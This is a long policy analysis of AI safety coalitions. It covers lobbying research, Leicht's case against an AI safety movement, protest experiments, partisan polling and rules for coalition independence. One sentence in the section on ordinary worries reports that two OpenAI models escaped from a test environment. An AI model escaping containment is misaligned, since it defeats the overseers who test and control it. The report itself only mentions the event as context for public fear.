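*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) tested the two kinds of diversity separately. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must invite public comments and answer them before it issues the final version. Dwidar collected comments co-signed by several organisations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. She measured influence by how much of a comment's language appeared in the final rule, since groups often suggest exact wording and agencies often copy it.

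Coalitions of different kinds of organisation had more influence. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019) gives the example of Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and describes the effects as "really striking". But it reports no such benefit for bipartisan coalitions, such as the ACLU with the National Rifle Association (NRA). Shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence, because an agency may have already wanted the change and found a convenient way to phrase it. That problem applies to both kinds of coalition, though, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

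This is awkward for a campaign that advertises itself as uniting left and right. Perhaps unelected officials have less use for political cover than senators do. If so, a left–right coalition might still help in Congress, though none of these studies tested that directly. Bipartisanship may also help indirectly. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may put more work into a politically mixed coalition if they see the mixture as a sign that it will succeed.

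Another study of rulemaking, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021), looked at groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. A coalition's organisational diversity and financial capacity predicted influence for these groups' most disadvantaged members, but joining a coalition did not by itself predict it.

### When does diversity hurt?

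*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) studied 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were significantly more likely than uniform ones to get what they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but were less successful on issues that attracted little.

Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching an issue, so they look for policies with broad support. Competition also gives members of a diverse coalition more reason to overcome their differences. When few groups are watching, members still have to work to agree with each other, but politicians care less about how many different interests the coalition represents.

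The moratorium fits this pattern quite well. It passed the House while few people were paying attention, and failed in the Senate after governors, unions and Bannon had all come out against it. However, Junk studied positions within lobbying coalitions, and these opponents hardly formed one. A coalition trying to influence the technical details of AI testing, which few voters follow, might do better to send a small group of specialists.

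According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of Robin Phinney's book *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), nonprofits representing poor people joined with unlikely, better-resourced partners and drove federal welfare reform in the late 1990s. Phinney also found that diverse coalitions are more likely to form when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain, and the two sides are closely matched. AI policy meets at least the first two conditions.

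### What can a legislator learn from a strange alliance?

The usual explanation for why breadth helps is that legislators learn more when opponents agree than when allies do. If two groups agree about everything, a legislator who knows one group's view can guess the other's, but if two groups that usually disagree both support a proposal, each must have found its own reason to.

Suppose a legislator thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two groups endorses 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones. After one endorsement, the legislator should be 67% confident that the proposal is good. A second endorsement should raise that to 80% if the second group judges the proposal independently, but should change nothing if the group is an ally that endorses whatever the first one does.

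Suppose the legislator suspects that the second group signed as part of a deal, regardless of the proposal's merits. If the legislator puts the chance of this at 50%, both endorsements justify only 72% confidence. The suspicion removes more than half of the second group's contribution, even though it may be false. If the legislator is certain there was a deal, the second endorsement provides no evidence about the proposal.

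The moratorium's opponents were less open to this suspicion because they had objected separately and for visibly different reasons. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is more open to it because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the guests and organised the text. A legislator who thinks organised support looks artificial could count all the declaration's endorsements as one endorsement from FLI.

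Legislators also want to know who will be angry with them. A union with a million members can turn voters against a senator whether it joined a campaign spontaneously or after months of meetings with Max Tegmark. An arranged alliance is weaker evidence than a spontaneous one that a proposal is wise, but it can still be good evidence that opposing the proposal would lose votes. Legislators would have to doubt that the members support their leaders before dismissing that evidence too.

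Cohen and colleagues suggest that groups may not need to coordinate closely to benefit from diversity. California's committee staff list everyone who has written in support of a bill, so legislators can see the range of supporters on one page. Separate letters would also give legislators less reason to suspect a deal. But the coalition could lose some control over its message, since each group would write its own letter.

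### Partners who hide bad news

Another reason to discount a joint position is that its backers may have withheld unfavourable findings. In *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, Dodyk (2024) uses a mathematical model of two groups that investigate policies and report to a policymaker. The groups can withhold findings but can't fake them. Competing groups have a reason to reveal good news about their own proposals, but groups that have agreed on a joint proposal may keep looking until one of them finds something favourable, and withhold the rest.

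In Dodyk's illustration of the model, a policy has a 25% chance of being good before anyone investigates, and one favourable result raises this to 60%. If one partner gets an unfavourable result and the other then gets a favourable one, the chance given both results is only 33%, but the coalition can report just the second. A policymaker who sees one favourable result, and knows that an earlier one may have been left out, should be about 51% confident that the policy is good. If she adopts any policy that is at least 45% likely to be good, she will adopt this one, although she would have rejected it had she seen both results.

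In the model, this happens when the partners differ moderately and the policymaker has no strong alternative. When the alternative is stronger, partners may have to combine favourable evidence to persuade her, and then a coalition can help her make a better decision. A broad alliance can therefore leave a legislator better or worse informed, but Dodyk doesn't estimate how often each happens. A legislator could protect herself by asking coalition members separately what evidence they had found against their own proposal.

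### Did breadth come before success?

The largest problem with the research is that a demand's likely success may attract a broad coalition. Groups like to be on the winning side, and popular ideas attract many kinds of supporters. If churches and businesses backed a bill because they could see it would advance anyway, a researcher would find that bills with diverse support do better even if diversity had no effect.

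The moratorium vote is an extreme example. Most of the Republicans among the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium did so because it was already losing. Someone who saw only the final list, which ranged from Sanders to Cruz, might conclude instead that the senators' unity had defeated it.

Lorenz tries to deal with this by controlling for how many groups lobbied on each bill, how evenly matched the two sides were, how many legislators sponsored it, and whether its main sponsor belonged to the majority party or the committee. None of these controls directly measures how popular a bill's content was before anyone lobbied on it. He also argues that although advancing bills attract more groups, nobody has shown that they attract more *kinds* of group, or that latecomers consistently support them. That is reasonable, but the lack of such studies is weak evidence that neither happens.

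The studies could also be biased in the other direction, making breadth look less useful than it is. If groups look for unlikely partners mainly when they face strong opposition, as Phinney's work suggests, then diverse coalitions will often form around difficult causes and lose more often for that reason. This may partly explain why some early research, as Dodyk notes, found no relationship, or a negative one, between working in a coalition and success.

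Researchers could learn more by sending legislative staff the same AI bill with different, randomly chosen lists of supporters and asking which version deserves a hearing. One list might contain five technology-policy groups, another a union, a church and a business association, and a third the same mixed groups with a note that one foundation had brought them together. Comparing the answers would measure how much diversity helps a bill and how much it hurts when the coalition looks arranged, at least among staff reading a list in an experiment.

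FLI could help with a simpler test by publishing the date each organisation endorsed the declaration. If a legislature later adopts one of the declaration's principles, researchers could see which unions and churches had signed when adoption still looked hopeless.

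## What does a controversial partner cost the others?

Studies of lobbying estimate what one more partner adds on average, but some partners also have a reputation that the others must answer for. Amy Kremer helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol, and many progressives consider Steve Bannon's politics dangerous. A union or a scientist who signs a statement with either of them may lose supporters.

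Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, warned of such costs in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in 2025, before the Statement on Superintelligence and Humans First existed. He urged funders to distance themselves from any attempt to build a popular movement for AI safety. He gave four reasons, and events have since tested each to some extent.

### Demands that go out of date

Leicht's first reason is that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, so the useful demands keep changing. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training a model, would already have been stuck with an unworkable policy. A few specialists can drop a demand quickly, but members of a large movement joined because of the demand and may see a change as betrayal. Leicht compares such a movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European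 Union, which united very different people behind one policy but couldn't easily move them to another.

Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. The leaders of an AI safety movement would find it hard to show members why a new demand was better than the old one, because changes in the risk of extinction can't be observed.

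The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has mostly avoided this problem by asking for something that doesn't depend on technical details. Its demand to prohibit superintelligence isn't tied to any model or amount of computation, and it went from the October 2025 statement into the March 2026 declaration almost unchanged. In the autumn of 2026, meanwhile, specialists were debating outside evaluators and then limits on perplexity, which would probably be hard to rally the public behind. Leicht worried that politicians could answer a general call for regulation with a law that did little for safety, and FLI's durable wording doesn't remove that danger.

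Humans First, on the other hand, changed its emphasis easily. It began by asking politicians to refuse AI companies' money, supported a call for model testing in May, and was protesting against data centres by July. The group did split, as Leicht might have expected, but over political party rather than any of these demands. Perhaps it was too young for its members to have become attached to its first demand.

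### Takeover by more popular causes

Leicht also expected that most people would join such a movement over lost jobs, inequality, the environment or dislike of technology companies. These causes are easier to campaign on than loss of control, so they would gradually come to dominate the movement. He thought the result could be an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

Something like this happened to Humans First when data centres became its main issue. The safety movement worries about losing its message to populists, but it has also influenced one. Bernie Sanders, whose politics centres on the power of billionaires, adopted the movement's main demand and made it stricter. He had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

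It is unclear whether populists would keep to that message in government. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that their interest in advanced AI is incidental, and that members of Congress risk little by proposing bills that are unlikely to pass. He would have preferred a deal with the "tech right", the people around David Sacks who connect the Trump administration to Silicon Valley, because they at least understand the technology. The Sanders–Casar bill is not conclusive evidence either way, since its sponsors knew that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass it. Their choices in 2027, when Democrats control the House and have to decide which bills to spend time on, will be better evidence.

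### Suspicion of genuine support

The third argument is about how politicians interpret protest. Leicht imagines a movement of 5,000 people. A senator doesn't much need their votes, but may take them as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. If a sponsor recruited the 5,000, they are weak evidence of what other voters think, and the senator may also start to doubt people who would have complained without a sponsor. Leicht thought the campaign against the state-law moratorium had worked because politicians believed the opposition was genuine.

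The accusations he predicted arrived within weeks of Humans First's launch. But the previous autumn, before Humans First existed, Sacks had already accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global campaign. According to *The Devil You Know*, he could criticise the AI safety movement without starting a fight in his own party because no senator belongs to it. If he had dismissed fears about jobs or children in the same way, powerful Republicans would have objected. Safety advocates were therefore likely to face this charge whether or not they built a movement.

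By the same reasoning, having conservative partners should give safety groups some protection, because attacking the coalition also means attacking Bannon's audience. Any protection was incomplete, since Sacks still attacked Humans First.

There is no sign that the accusations reduced public support. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. The share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% to 21%. These polls don't measure what politicians believe, which was the subject of Leicht's claim, but they may still weaken his argument, because politicians who can read polls have less need to judge public opinion from crowds.

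### Blame for other people's actions

Leicht's last argument is that experts will be blamed for what activists do. Most people don't know the case for AI safety in detail, so they will judge it by its most visible supporters. Opponents will link the experts to the activists, especially if the two groups share funders.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI. Transformer reports that he had apparently posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Posting on an open chat server doesn't make someone a real member of the group that runs it, but the group can expect reporters to search the server after a crime.

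The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had a similar problem with an employee, John Sherman. A little over two weeks after CAIS hired him to lead its public engagement, clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". CAIS parted ways with him and said the remarks didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

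Leicht predicted that a movement's worst moments would seriously harm the experts, and the April firebombing was a severe test of that prediction. If the attack made worry about AI disreputable, the effect was hard to see in the months that followed. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier." In Navigator's October poll, 48% of respondents put independent experts among the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, more than chose a new federal agency or the companies. There is no matching figure from before the attack, so trust in experts may have fallen from a higher level.

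### The case for ordinary worries

Transformer's article includes several replies to Leicht. Alexander McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, said that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that the laws would reflect whichever groups had organised. He called Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics". McCoy argued that lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children share a cause, which is that a few investors and executives hold enormous power and answer to nobody. He said that someone who starts out worried about one of these harms can therefore come to see the larger danger. Sherman likewise wants to use "side roads" to lead people to extinction risk, starting from their worries about their children and local data centres.

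Kremer moved from data centres and children's safety to warnings of extinction, and many others may have done the same. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But people may have learned to fear extinction from the news, since the heads of AI companies were giving the same warning that month and two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July. Researchers could find out by interviewing the same members of a data-centre group several times over a year or two.

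The other reply is that private persuasion had already stalled. For years, safety researchers had mostly talked to executives, officials and one another, while the industry built a well-funded lobby. Transformer cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 AI safety experts most often complained that their field was too insular and argued too theoretically. Yudkowsky and Soares had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, but in 2025 they published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even so, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco where Soares spoke drew only a few dozen to a couple of hundred people.

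This reply addresses a weaker position than Leicht's. He agreed that safety advocates had won little recently and didn't want them to rely on experts alone. He favoured small groups that each speak for one constituency on one issue, such as Encode, which is known for youth advocacy and worked on laws against sexual images of children. If one of these groups misbehaves, opponents can't easily blame the rest.

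California's 2026 chatbot law supports Leicht's approach, because child-safety groups helped win it by talking about children. It also illustrates McCoy's worry. The law lets families sue over a chatbot that harms a child, but it does nothing to prevent the loss of control of a superintelligence, and a parents' group has no particular reason to ask for that protection next.

### Should AI safety groups have a second cause?

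Even a group that chooses its partners carefully can lose supporters by talking about unrelated causes. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth and then keeps posting about zoning. Her audience would wonder how worried she really was. The essay accepts that AI safety needs politics, including licensing, treaties and control of computing power. It calls everything else "hobby politics" and argues that each stated opinion on immigration or the Middle East loses people who might have agreed about AI.

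The essay uses climate change as a warning. Campaigners had a message that should have appealed to everyone, but the issue still divided the parties. The essay gives three causes: threatened industries spent decades presenting climate policy as left-wing, the proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted, and activists commented on every other cause. It therefore recommends that AI safety organisations take no position on issues outside AI and that their public figures keep their other opinions private. It also recommends cultivating champions on both the left and the right.

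Several readers disagreed. One argued that the left has wanted to restrain AI for years and is the natural ally, so refusing to join it for the sake of balance wastes a chance. Others doubted the lesson from climate change, and one pointed out that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action. Another said that many people in AI safety see their various causes as a single failure to coordinate and wouldn't recognise the line between a mission and a hobby.

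The essay's advice is sensible for a research institute, which can control what it publishes, but harder to apply to a coalition, partly because the essay's recommendations conflict with each other. Politicians and broadcasters who can bring voters with them nearly always have other causes, and those causes are why the voters listen. Bannon would be a much less useful champion if he stopped talking about immigration. A coalition can limit its shared text to AI, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration mostly does, but it has to accept that its partners will keep talking about their other causes.

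### Experiments on protest and association

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on how people react to protests that are highly disruptive or seem harmful to others. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) gives the total sample as 3,399. Participants read about movements that used tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. They supported these movements less than movements that protested more moderately, and in five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less.

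Extreme tactics can cost a group support even among people who agree with its cause. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less after reading that they had blocked the entrance to a clinic. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and the activists generally expected such tactics to increase public support. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) reports two newer studies of climate protest that also found less support for disruptive groups.

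Those experiments were about the protesters themselves. The radical flank effect is a change in support for moderate groups caused by more extreme groups in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it with 1,116 people reading about animal rights and 1,656 reading about climate change. Each person first read about a group with moderate or radical aims and moderate or radical tactics, then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone.

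When the first group used radical tactics, support for the second, more moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and readers identified with them more. The radicals themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, they lost almost a full point, about four times what the moderates gained.

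Radical *aims* made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group. The effect of radical tactics did not depend on whether the reader was a Republican or a Democrat.

A third experiment measured what happens when a respected institution takes a side in an election. In 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023) tested the effect in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* by recruiting 4,260 Americans the following summer and telling a random half about the endorsement. The others read about the journal's new visual design.

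News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' confidence in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37.1% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*, and news of the endorsement reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less (0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations). Biden supporters' confidence in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11. The endorsement didn't noticeably change views of either candidate.

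### What carries over to a shared signature?

None of these experiments involved people signing the same text. The benefit from a radical flank is the least likely to carry over to a joint statement, because it came from a contrast between two separate groups. Simpson and colleagues expect the effect to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the moderates and the radicals are one group. Signing the same statement gives opponents evidence for that claim. CAIS might look more reasonable beside a disruptive protest it had nothing to do with, but it would be unwise to expect the same benefit after signing a letter with the protesters. The experiment also made the contrast easy to notice, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other.

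The finding about aims is more reassuring for co-signers. If one group's more extreme aims don't turn voters against a moderate group, FLI probably loses little when one signatory of its declaration wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. This is a guess, because a signature creates a closer connection than the experiment did.

In the experiments on extreme protest, participants judged activists on what the activists had just done for the movement. The results would therefore apply if a partner blocked roads or damaged property in the coalition's name. They are much less relevant to Kremer, whose connection to January 6 comes from another cause and predates Humans First by five years.

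Zhang's results are the most worrying because the losses were much larger, but Zhang studied an endorsement, which tells people whom to vote for, and a statement on AI doesn't do that. Zhang contrasts the results with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. A scientist who signs a call for AI rules is closer to that case. The risk is greater when the coalition itself becomes tied to a party, as Humans First did when it adopted the "America First" label. Progressives in Congress could create the same problem from the other side by making the superintelligence ban a priority for Democratic presidential candidates.

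Surprise also increased the loss of trust. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it. A coalition that is open about its partisan members from the beginning may therefore lose less trust than one whose supporters find out about them from a hostile article.

We don't know what happens when a statement carries prominent names from both sides, such as Bannon and Susan Rice. Suppose each name had effects as large as the endorsement's, raising trust by 0.11 standard deviations among people on the same side and lowering it by 0.85 among people on the other. This is probably too pessimistic. If readers judged the two names separately, trust in the statement would fall by 0.74 standard deviations among both Democrats and Republicans. If they took the pair as a sign that AI wasn't a party matter, the loss could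 disappear. FLI's approach depends on the second reaction, which it could test cheaply by showing people the same statement with Bannon's name, Rice's, both or neither.

### Have Americans split by party?

If controversial partners had made AI regulation a party issue, Republicans and Democrats should now disagree about whether to have more of it. Four surveys from 2026 asked about this in different ways. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that majorities in every party group thought the government had done too little, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives the breakdown. The AI Policy Institute asked about a formal review of the most advanced models before release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) surveyed 2,980 people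 in October for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Star-Telegram (AI Policy Institute), 2026 | Review models before release | 76% | – | 64% |
| Navigator Research, October | Want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% |
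| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Government is doing too little | 86% | 72% | 68% |

Support is 12 to 24 points higher among Democrats, but most Republicans agree in every survey. The gap was smaller in both October surveys than in the Annenberg survey early in the year. The pollsters asked different questions, so this doesn't establish a trend, but it gives no support to the idea that the parties are moving apart. Bannon can't take the credit for Republican support. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans, including most Republicans, don't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres.

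Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trusted more with AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. In an April Fox News poll, Democrats led 51% to 46%, within the margin of error.

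The disagreement appears when a poll question mentions the drawbacks of regulation. Politico found respondents who saw a real risk to humanity, but the public as a whole was split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll, published in October, in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. People can want both if they don't have to choose between them. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had already chosen differently when they shared a stage in Washington, and a campaign for a slowdown would make their voters choose too.

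## What rules let a coalition keep its independence?

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon can keep wanting opposite policies towards China as long as neither claims the other's support. To hold them to that, a coalition needs rules about what the shared text says, who may use it and who pays for it. Campaigners made such rules long before anyone tried to ban superintelligence, and sociologists have studied some of their coalitions.

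### What the research covers

In *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, Staggenborg (1986) examined how American groups that campaigned for legal abortion worked together. She found that groups with similar strategies and beliefs were more likely to cooperate. According to *Alliance Building across Social Movements* (Beamish and Luebbers 2009), she also found that even small differences in belief were hard to bridge when groups were competing for resources and success seemed remote. Threats, such as cuts to public funding for abortions, and new opportunities brought groups together.

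*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) summarises a study by Hathaway and Meyer (1993) of groups that lobbied for peace in the 1980s. Hathaway and Meyer found that threats and plentiful resources encouraged groups to join forces, but that a coalition could also drain its members' resources and make them compete harder.

Levi and Murphy's *Coalitions of Contention* (2006) compares successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Shared interests and a shared way of describing the problem were necessary but not enough. Some of the failed attempts had shared interests too, which a study of successes alone would have missed. Each group also had to expect some benefit from pooling resources, and had to convince the others that it would keep its promises and help settle the inevitable disputes.

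Van Dyke and Amos review studies of many movements, from nineteenth-century campaigns for clean food to protests against the Iraq War. Their most useful conclusion for broad statements is that the more closely partners work together, the more they need to agree. Loose agreement can be enough for a brief alliance, but groups that attend meetings and plan events together need more.

These researchers mostly studied why coalitions form, how long they last and whether they win. Beamish and Luebbers, for example, examined a Boston coalition of neighbourhood activists and peace groups that opposed a laboratory for dangerous pathogens. They counted it as a success because it held together across divisions of race and class, even though Boston University built the laboratory. Longevity is a poor measure of independence, because a captured coalition could last just as long, especially if the partner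 that captured it was rich.

None of these researchers assigned rules to coalitions at random either, so they can't show that a particular rule kept a coalition independent. Their work gives the most support to making a narrow demand, keeping the partners' organisations separate and not depending on one funder. The case for verifying signatures and telling members who is paying comes mainly from recent failures in AI campaigns. The case for requiring consent before anyone reuses a name, agreeing on spokespeople and setting an end date rests mostly on practitioners' judgement.

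### A narrow demand with stated limits

A coalition's aim can change without deception. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, describes how this happened to Mobilization for Survival, an umbrella group that began coordinating American anti-nuclear campaigns in 1977. Peace organisations concerned with weapons and war dominated it at first. The founders had wanted more members, but the local activists who joined later were often more worried about nuclear power. Once these activists had become the majority and were getting most of the press coverage, they pushed the group into opposing nuclear technology in general.

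The Global Health Technologies Coalition also had trouble as it grew, because its members' priorities diverged. According to *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), ORS Impact's literature review for the Public Welfare Foundation, participants recommended agreeing on basic principles early and requiring new members to apply, so that those who joined would already accept the principles. This is the participants' opinion, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a similar coalition that let anyone in.

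A narrow demand also leaves members less to fight over. The June 12 Coalition formed in 1981 to prepare for a United Nations meeting on the arms race, and its members disagreed over whether to call only for a nuclear freeze or also protest a much wider set of injustices. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the member groups, thought a coalition could contain people with all sorts of positions on Cuba, abortion and military budgets, but couldn't campaign on all of them at once. Kretschmer agrees that a narrow message was the better choice for this event. But the demonstrations were still enormous, so a broad message may strain relations among organisers more than it reduces turnout.

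Coalition partners can support a narrow demand for different reasons. In the clean food campaigns of the late nineteenth century, western farmers blamed eastern big business for adulterated food. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League said that women had to organise because they protected the household. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu, whose study Van Dyke and Amos discuss, concluded that these differences helped make the coalition broad.

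A text should also say what its signers are *not* asking for, because someone who wants more can stretch even a narrow demand. In the earlier model of vague demands, a written upper limit protected the signer who wanted the least. Van Dyke and Amos's review includes no comparison of texts with and without such limits, so this half of the rule rests on reasoning alone.

A coalition with a narrow demand loses people who think the demand misses the point. Older peace groups complained that a nuclear freeze would do nothing about the conditions that cause wars, and a union could make a similar complaint about a superintelligence ban that doesn't mention jobs.

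### Separate organisations that share only a demand

In the 1980s, feminists and conservatives in the United States both campaigned against pornography. Whittier, in *Rethinking Coalitions*, traced their dealings through congressional hearings, Supreme Court briefs and archives, including the papers of Attorney General Edwin Meese. The two movements had separate networks and separate allies in government. They openly opposed each other's wider politics, and their limited cooperation was mostly partial or secret. Whittier calls such movements "collaborative adversaries" and thinks "coalition" is the wrong word for them.

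Keeping apart gave the two movements only some protection. Many writers called them a coalition anyway, and Whittier notes that people who cooperate with an opponent risk criticism, and even a split, within their own movement. Separation also doesn't give the two sides equal influence, and their relative strength affects which version of the policy wins. The partners may become opponents once one of them has got what it wanted. According to Whittier, this is essentially what happened over pornography.

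AI campaigners would be unwise to copy the secrecy. A hidden meeting between a union and a Bannon ally would look much worse in a newspaper than an announced one, and it would mislead the public about who is working with whom. The opponents of the state-law moratorium did better by writing separate public letters.

Separate organisations suit left–right alliances because the two sides rarely agree enough for anything closer. Whittier cites a comparison of many case studies in which even a shared threat didn't produce a coalition between groups with substantially different ideologies. Humans First tried to put both sides in one organisation, and its nonpartisan version lasted about a month. Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration have stayed on the same list for much longer, probably because signing required little of them.

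However, separate groups can make separate deals, as Common Sense Media did with OpenAI. A single organisation could have refused the deal by a vote, or at least delayed it. Partners who want to stay separate can reduce this risk by promising to tell each other before they negotiate with a company, which is a much smaller commitment than promising not to negotiate.

### Limits on any one funder

A rich partner can change a coalition's aims without giving any orders. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, originally put their rights and autonomy first. According to research by Clifford Bob that Van Dyke and Amos summarise, they began to emphasise pollution and economic exploitation instead to win support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. Both grievances were real and the support helped, but the Ogoni had reordered their demands to suit richer organisations.

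Depending on a funder is dangerous even when the funder does not want to control the coalition. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, largely because unions supplied support staff and means of communication. When those resources declined, the network collapsed, though ideological differences and poor communication contributed too.

Coalitions are usually advised to choose funding that fits their purpose. ORS Impact's principle is that money should help a coalition reach its goals, not dictate them. A cap on each funder's share of the budget is easier to check. If the cap is *c* and the other funders together give *R*, the largest gift *G* must satisfy *G* ≤ *c*(*G* + *R*), so *G* can be at most *cR*/(1 − *c*). With a cap of one third, the largest funder can give up to $150,000 if the others give $300,000, but it can't give anything until another funder does.

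A strict cap on one donor's share of funding is impractical for a new group, which often has only one willing donor. Humans First could not have started with a loan from the Center for AI Safety under such a cap. A more workable rule would let a founder pay for most of the first year and require its share to fall on a published schedule. The research shows why dependence is a problem, but not that a cap of one third is better than one half, or that any cap works.

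A cap also has to count staff, venues and polling, as the Wisconsin case suggests. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the meeting in New Orleans, paid for the poll and organised the assembly in Washington. A cap that counted only cash grants to the declaration's members would miss most of FLI's influence.

### Verified signatures

Strangers signed the 2023 pause letter as Sam Altman and Bill Gates because there were no checks on signatures. False names embarrass the organiser and harm the real signers, whose own names become less believable.

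Checking 65,000 signatures thoroughly, at two minutes each, would take about 2,170 hours, more than a year of full-time work. An organiser can reasonably confirm ordinary signers through an automatic email and contact prominent ones personally, since reporters quote them and pranksters imitate them. The organiser should publish the confirmed and unconfirmed totals separately.

When an organisation endorses the statement, an organiser can ask someone with authority there to confirm its exact name and how it wants to appear on the list, to avoid mistakes like the one over the AFL-CIO's name. The coalition will lose a few endorsements from enthusiastic employees whose boards never agreed, but it is better off without those endorsements.

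### Funders disclosed before anyone signs

A coalition's organiser should state near the top of any invitation who wrote the text, who is paying for the campaign and what they stand to gain. This rule would have helped the child-safety groups that the OpenAI-funded coalition approached. If a new funder joins later, the organiser should tell members before accepting the money and let them withdraw their names.

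Some people will decline to join once they know about the funding, as Josh Golin of Fairplay did. A group that would leave over the funding causes much less trouble if it never joins, because a refusal is less likely to make the news than a departure. The greater loss may be donors who stay away because they have honest reasons for remaining anonymous, such as an AI company employee who fears for their job. A coalition could offer to describe such a donor without a name, as "an employee of an AI company who gave $20,000", and let members decide whether that is enough.

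There is little research on this rule, and the 14 groups in California are a tiny sample. Levi and Murphy's finding gives the rule some indirect support. If partners join only when they can believe each other's promises, hiding the sponsor probably wouldn't help for long.

### Consent before a name is reused

Someone who signs a text hasn't agreed to have their name used in an advertisement, a letter about a bill or a fundraising email. Reusing signers' names is perhaps the easiest way to capture a coalition, because the names are already public and the person using them may sincerely believe the signers would approve.

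A coalition that requires every member to agree will rarely act. Suppose 40 organisations each have a 95% chance of approving a new letter, independently of one another. The chance that all of them approve is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If each organisation instead decides only whether to add its own name, the letter will carry 38 names on average. ORS Impact calls this the opt-in model, in which a central body sets the strategy and members join for particular objectives. Silence should count as a refusal, and each approval should cover only one use of the organisation's name.

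Opting in still takes time. The compromise over the state-law moratorium fell apart within days, and few union boards meet that quickly. A member that wants to react overnight can speak for itself, but the coalition will sometimes respond too late. The opt-in rule should cover contact details as well as names. If a campaigner emails the 65,000 signers of an AI statement about a data centre, the campaigner is using their support for something else, even if no names are published.

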